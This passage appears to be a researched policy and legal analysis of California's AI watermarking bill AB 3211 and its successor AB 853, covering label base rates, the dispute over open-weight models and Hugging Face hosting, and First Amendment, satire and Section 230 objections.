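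Boender compared the labels to the cookie notices that European rules had produced, which people learn to click away without reading. The coalition called this "notification fatigue" in its letters. In June it worried about labels on all AI-generated content, including art and satire, but in August it no longer mentioned art and satire and warned about marks on all content, "whether AI-generated or not". The change is consistent with the final text, under which ordinary uploads without readable data would also have carried a label.

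Viewers might have learned little from the "unknown provenance" label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and 40 of those still have their marks, while 50 of the 950 human-made posts carry camera marks. The label then appears on the other 910 posts, of which 10, or about 1%, are AI-made. A viewer who took it as a sign that a post was AI-made would nearly always be wrong. The labels on the 40 marked AI-made posts would be far more useful, but viewers might have stopped looking at labels by then.

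In an analysis reproduced by CalMatters, staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee doubted that even an accurate label would persuade everyone. They cited a poll in which a quarter of Americans believed that the FBI had instigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which millions had watched live. They thought a watermark was unlikely to stop people who distrust authority from believing a fake they wanted to believe.

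## The disputes over open-weight models and free speech

Legislative staff worried that AB 3211 might outlaw open-weight models and that parts of it might conflict with federal protections for speech and for websites. Two newsletter writers, Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz, pursued the first concern. TechNet and its industry partners barely touched on either. In their floor alert and June letter, they did not mention open-weight models, the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. TechNet (2024) did not raise them in August either. Until August, the coalition did object to labels on art and satire.

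### The ban on open-weight models

The March text barred the distribution of any open-source AI system whose watermarking could be removed, which covers practically every open-weight model. When a company runs an image generator on its own servers, users receive only the finished picture, with the mark already in it. They can try to damage the mark, but they cannot stop the company's software from adding it.

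Someone who downloads an open-weight image generator controls the whole process, so they can remove the watermark. If separate code adds it, they can delete that code or change a setting. If the developer has trained the model itself to produce watermarked images, they can train it further on unmarked ones until the watermark fades. Retraining takes more skill, but one person can do it and share the altered model with everyone else.

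Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in April that the clause was "effectively banning the release of open-source GenAI systems in California". They expected it to rule out Meta's Llama 2, one of the largest such models. They also warned that many small businesses build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. Staff acknowledged that people can alter open models to make deepfake pornography and propaganda, but added that outside experts can inspect them in ways that closed models do not allow. Wicks agreed to delete the clause.

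The April text of AB 3211 required developers of downloadable models to test whether users could disable the watermarking. Users would nearly always have been able to, and the developer would then have had to report it.

Deleting the ban left a gap, because a marking duty does little about a service whose operator has deleted the marking code. In 2026, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how people had used open models to build cheap "nudification" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Such sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. But a Californian ban could not have recalled the copies of the models that people already had, and it would have heavily burdened every legitimate user.

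### Ball's argument about Hugging Face

The April amendments also created a rule for hosting platforms, the websites from which people download AI systems. A platform could not offer a generative AI system that did not place "maximally indelible" watermarks in its output. Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, argued in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that this might force Hugging Face to take down most of its generative models, because most had no watermarking. Ball made a stronger claim in *California's Other Big AI Bill*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, writing that the clause "would seem to apply to all existing models on HuggingFace".

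The argument depends on whether a model counts as a "generative AI system", and Ball acknowledged that the bill did not settle this. Hugging Face could have said that it hosted only components, since model weights do nothing until someone runs them with other software. That defence looks weak, because the March text had defined a generative AI system as a class of AI models. Ball also pointed out that people usually download models from such sites, so a rule about downloads that excluded models would have done very little.

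The exception for older systems would not have helped much. It let providers keep some unwatermarked systems available but did not mention hosts, so the bill, read literally, would have let a developer keep offering an old model while barring Hugging Face from hosting it. The 10 June text deleted the exception anyway. Ball was writing after that, since both articles give the July 2026 start date that Wicks accepted later in June.

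Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, treated the exception as still in force and argued that nobody knew how to build the 99% accurate decoder it called for. The alternative was to prove that a system could not make content people would mistake for real, which was impossible for any useful system. Mowshowitz concluded that the bill would ban essentially every existing system worth using. That conclusion was wrong for systems that companies run on their own servers, because they could have complied by adding watermarks before the start date. It was much closer to the truth for an open-weight model whose developer had moved on to other work.

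Hosts would also have struggled to check compliance. Ball doubted that Hugging Face could verify that every model was watermarked, and the clause had no exception for hosts that did not know a model was unmarked. Hosts cannot edit other people's systems, so the only obvious way to comply was to remove the models.

Ball was also right about the database of fingerprints that the June text required for potentially deceptive content. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people make with it on their own computers. The developer could add code that reports each item to a database, but users could delete that code as easily as they could delete the watermarking code.

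Some of Ball's other criticisms were sound but easier to fix. The June text covered every generative system, including one that a student might build to produce DNA sequences, where a watermark would mean changing the genome. What counted as "maximally indelible" could also change, since a better technique might appear six months after the industry agreed on a standard. Ball was less convincing in predicting that platforms would label a fake as authentic once someone stripped its watermark, because under the June text it should have received the "unknown provenance" label.

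### What survived in August, and AB 853

The August rewrite addressed several of these criticisms by dropping the database, excluding systems such as the DNA model and loosening the standard for marks. But it kept the hosting clause in a revised form, and AB 853, the 2025 law, contains another version of the clause.

| | AB 3211, 18 April to 24 June | AB 3211, 23 August | AB 853, from 1 January 2027 |
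|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is a host** | A website offering generative AI systems for download | A website offering them for use by Californians | A website or app offering source code or model weights for download |
| **What a host may not offer** | A system that does not place "maximally indelible" watermarks | A system that does not allow a provider to apply provenance data | A system that does not place the disclosures described in SB 942 |
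| **Must the host know?** | No | No | Yes |

The final version of AB 3211 covered more websites, because it included those that run a model for visitors without letting them download it, but it required much less of them. In the California Legislature's text of 23 August, a system had to *allow* marking "to the greatest extent possible", and the technology could come from a third party. A developer can add marking software to almost any open-weight image generator, so Hugging Face could probably have kept most of its models. Ball's argument, though strong against the text Ball had read, was therefore weak against the version that reached the Senate floor.

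The August text also required marks to be difficult to remove from a picture, but it did not require the marking step itself to be difficult to switch off. Anyone who substantially modified a model and released it publicly would have become a provider with their own marking duty, which largely answers Mowshowitz's question about who would be responsible for an altered model. Someone who altered a model and used it privately would have had no such duty.

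AB 853 answers Ball's question about models by naming model weights in its definition. It protects hosts that do not know a model is unmarked, but it is stricter than the final AB 3211 in one respect, because it requires a system to actually place the disclosures. According to Senate floor staff, violators face the existing penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Knowingly hosting one unmarked model for a year could therefore lead to about $1.8 million in penalties.

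The number of models the rule covers is uncertain. SB 942's marking duty applies only to providers with more than a million monthly users. If AB 853 covers only those providers' systems, it will affect few of the models on Hugging Face. If it covers any image generator that lacks the disclosures, Ball's concern applies again once someone notifies the site. The bill's digest refers to disclosures "pursuant to those provisions", which fits the narrower reading slightly better.

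### Disabling accounts

The free-speech objection that brought the quickest change was to a rule in the March text requiring platforms to disable the accounts of people who uploaded or distributed realistic AI content without disclosing it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the rule raised "substantial First Amendment concerns" and proposed the amendment that removed it.

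They did not spell out their reasoning, but the problem is that the state would have ordered platforms to close accounts. A platform may close an account under its own rules because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Under the bill, a user would have lost the ability to post anything because of one missing disclosure. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, partly because it blocked so much lawful speech. A similar ban on people who failed to label a picture would have been harder to defend.

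The April text still required platforms to warn users that they might face disciplinary action. The June text required a warning only of a possible breach of platform policy, and the August text dropped the warning.

### Compelled disclosures

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee raised this issue about the bill's provenance labels and the announcements it would require chatbots to make. They left the detailed analysis to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, whose staff concluded that the bill "does not appear to unlawfully compel speech".

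The Judiciary staff's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, relied on *Central Hudson* (1980), a Supreme Court case about commercial speech. As staff described the test, the government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly and materially advance that interest and be narrowly tailored. Staff thought preventing scams, fake child pornography and election deception was plainly a substantial interest, and that labels would help the public judge what it saw. They found the rule narrow enough because watermarking was "a relatively simple and easy task".

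That last point contradicted the privacy committee's staff, who had called watermarking "a tricky technology" and described several ways to defeat it. The Judiciary staff also weakened their own second point by then doubting that a watermark would persuade people inclined to believe a fake.

*Central Hudson* was an awkward choice because it concerned a ban on advertising. For required factual statements, courts more often start with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.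 This test is much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which courts usually apply to compelled noncommercial speech and which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

AB 3211's duty on AI providers fits *Zauderer* fairly well, because a company would have had to disclose a fact about its own product, namely that it had made a picture. The requirement to label a post "unknown provenance" is harder to justify.

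- **Whose speech it concerns.** Platforms would have attached the label to family photographs, jokes and political arguments, most of which are not commercial. The state could reply that the label describes only what the platform's software found. But in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about how to present posts in its feed as expression, which strengthens the platforms' side.
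- **Whether it is factual.** The label is literally true if the platform cannot read any provenance data. However, many viewers would probably take it as a hint that something is wrong with the picture, and most of the labelled pictures would be genuine. A photographer who had explained exactly where and when a picture was taken would still have received the label.
- **How much it burdens speech.** A small label that users can tap is a light burden. Sound is different. The April text required a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end of audio content, so two three-second announcements would have stretched a ten-second clip to 16 seconds. The August text dropped the repetition but still required an audible disclosure, except for sound recordings and music videos.

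A court could have upheld the label, but it was probably the disclosure in the final text most vulnerable to a legal challenge. AB 853 instead requires platforms to tell users whether provenance data is available, which is closer to a statement of fact.

Supporters did not answer the compelled-speech objection in legal terms, but the California Voter Foundation compared AB 3211 to the state's laws on disclosing campaign finances and naming the supporters of ballot measures. The comparison is partly persuasive because the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010). But those laws cover people who pay to influence elections, while AB 3211 would also have covered content unrelated to politics, such as holiday photographs.

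Four days after the bill lapsed, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled on a related California law, AB 587, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The 2022 law required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those provisions.

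The ruling would have mattered more for AB 3211's reporting requirements than for its labeling requirements. The June text required platforms to assess the spread of "disinformation related to elections or public health", which is very close to what the court objected to in AB 587. The August text made that assessment optional but still required a report on how platforms moderated deceptive synthetic content.

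### Art and satire

From April to June, TechNet and its coalition partners complained that AB 3211 treated all AI-generated content as "inherently bad or risky". They argued that a blanket labelling rule made a value judgment that consumers must know when AI was involved, even in "purely artistic or satirical content". They wanted the law to target misuse instead. Oakland Privacy similarly asked Wicks to concentrate on especially troublesome content.

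The coalition presented this as a matter of policy, but it also raises a constitutional question, because labeling satire can spoil the joke. Supporters could reply that satire also deceives people when someone reposts it without context. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice described her as a "diversity hire". He did not acknowledge that it was satire until two days later.

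California passed AB 2839 that September, partly in response. The law restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required labels on parody. The video's creator, Christopher Kohls, sued, and in October a federal judge blocked most of the law. The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and the judge found that a label that size would have filled Kohls's screen and drowned out the parody. The judge left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content.

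AB 3211 was easier to defend than AB 2839 because it did not single out political speech or punish satirists, and its labels only had to be legible. A hidden mark in a file does not interfere with satire. But the August text only partly addressed the coalition's objection. It applied the marking duty only to providers whose systems could make realistic fakes, but required them to mark everything those systems made. A cartoon of a talking dog from a general-purpose image generator would still have carried a mark, and a platform that detected the mark would have had to label the cartoon. The text exempted services that mainly offer professionally made games, television and films, but this would not have helped someone posting satire on a social network.

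Courage California, a civic group that supported AB 3211, told the Assembly that the bill "borrows heavily" from the EU's AI Act. But the bill had no equivalent to the act's narrower rule for deepfakes that are evidently artistic or satirical, which lets their creators disclose the use of AI in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work.

### Section 230

Section 230 bars treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee were less confident about Section 230 than they had been about compelled speech. They thought AB 3211 "may clear" Section 230 because the bill penalised a platform for failing to add a label, not for hosting a fake. But federal courts read Section 230 broadly, and staff warned that the bill might still conflict with it.

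Roommates.com required users to answer questions about matters such as their sex and sexual orientation, and used the answers to match them. In a case against the site, the Ninth Circuit held that it had helped to create its users' profiles and so lost its Section 230 protection for them. By the same logic, a provenance label is the platform's own content, and a penalty for leaving it off concerns the platform's own conduct. A platform could answer that the duty to label exists only because a user has posted something, and that complying means examining every post.

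Staff wrongly cited the Supreme Court's "broad application" of Section 230 after discussing two 2023 cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Gonzalez v. Google*. The Court decided *Taamneh* on whether the platforms had aided terrorists, and in *Gonzalez* it expressly declined to rule on Section 230.

A more relevant ruling came in August 2025, when the judge in Kohls's case held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, another 2024 law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Later that month, the judge struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. In April 2026, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that court proceedings had blocked enforcement of both laws.

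AB 2655 required platforms to decide which posts were deceptive and act on that judgment. The June version of AB 3211 was fairly similar, since it required platforms to look for unmarked AI content and label potentially deceptive writing. The August version required them only to show the data their software could read, or to say that the software had found none. This change left much less for Section 230 to override, but AB 2655 also covered labels, so the amendments did not entirely remove the risk that Section 230 would override the bill.
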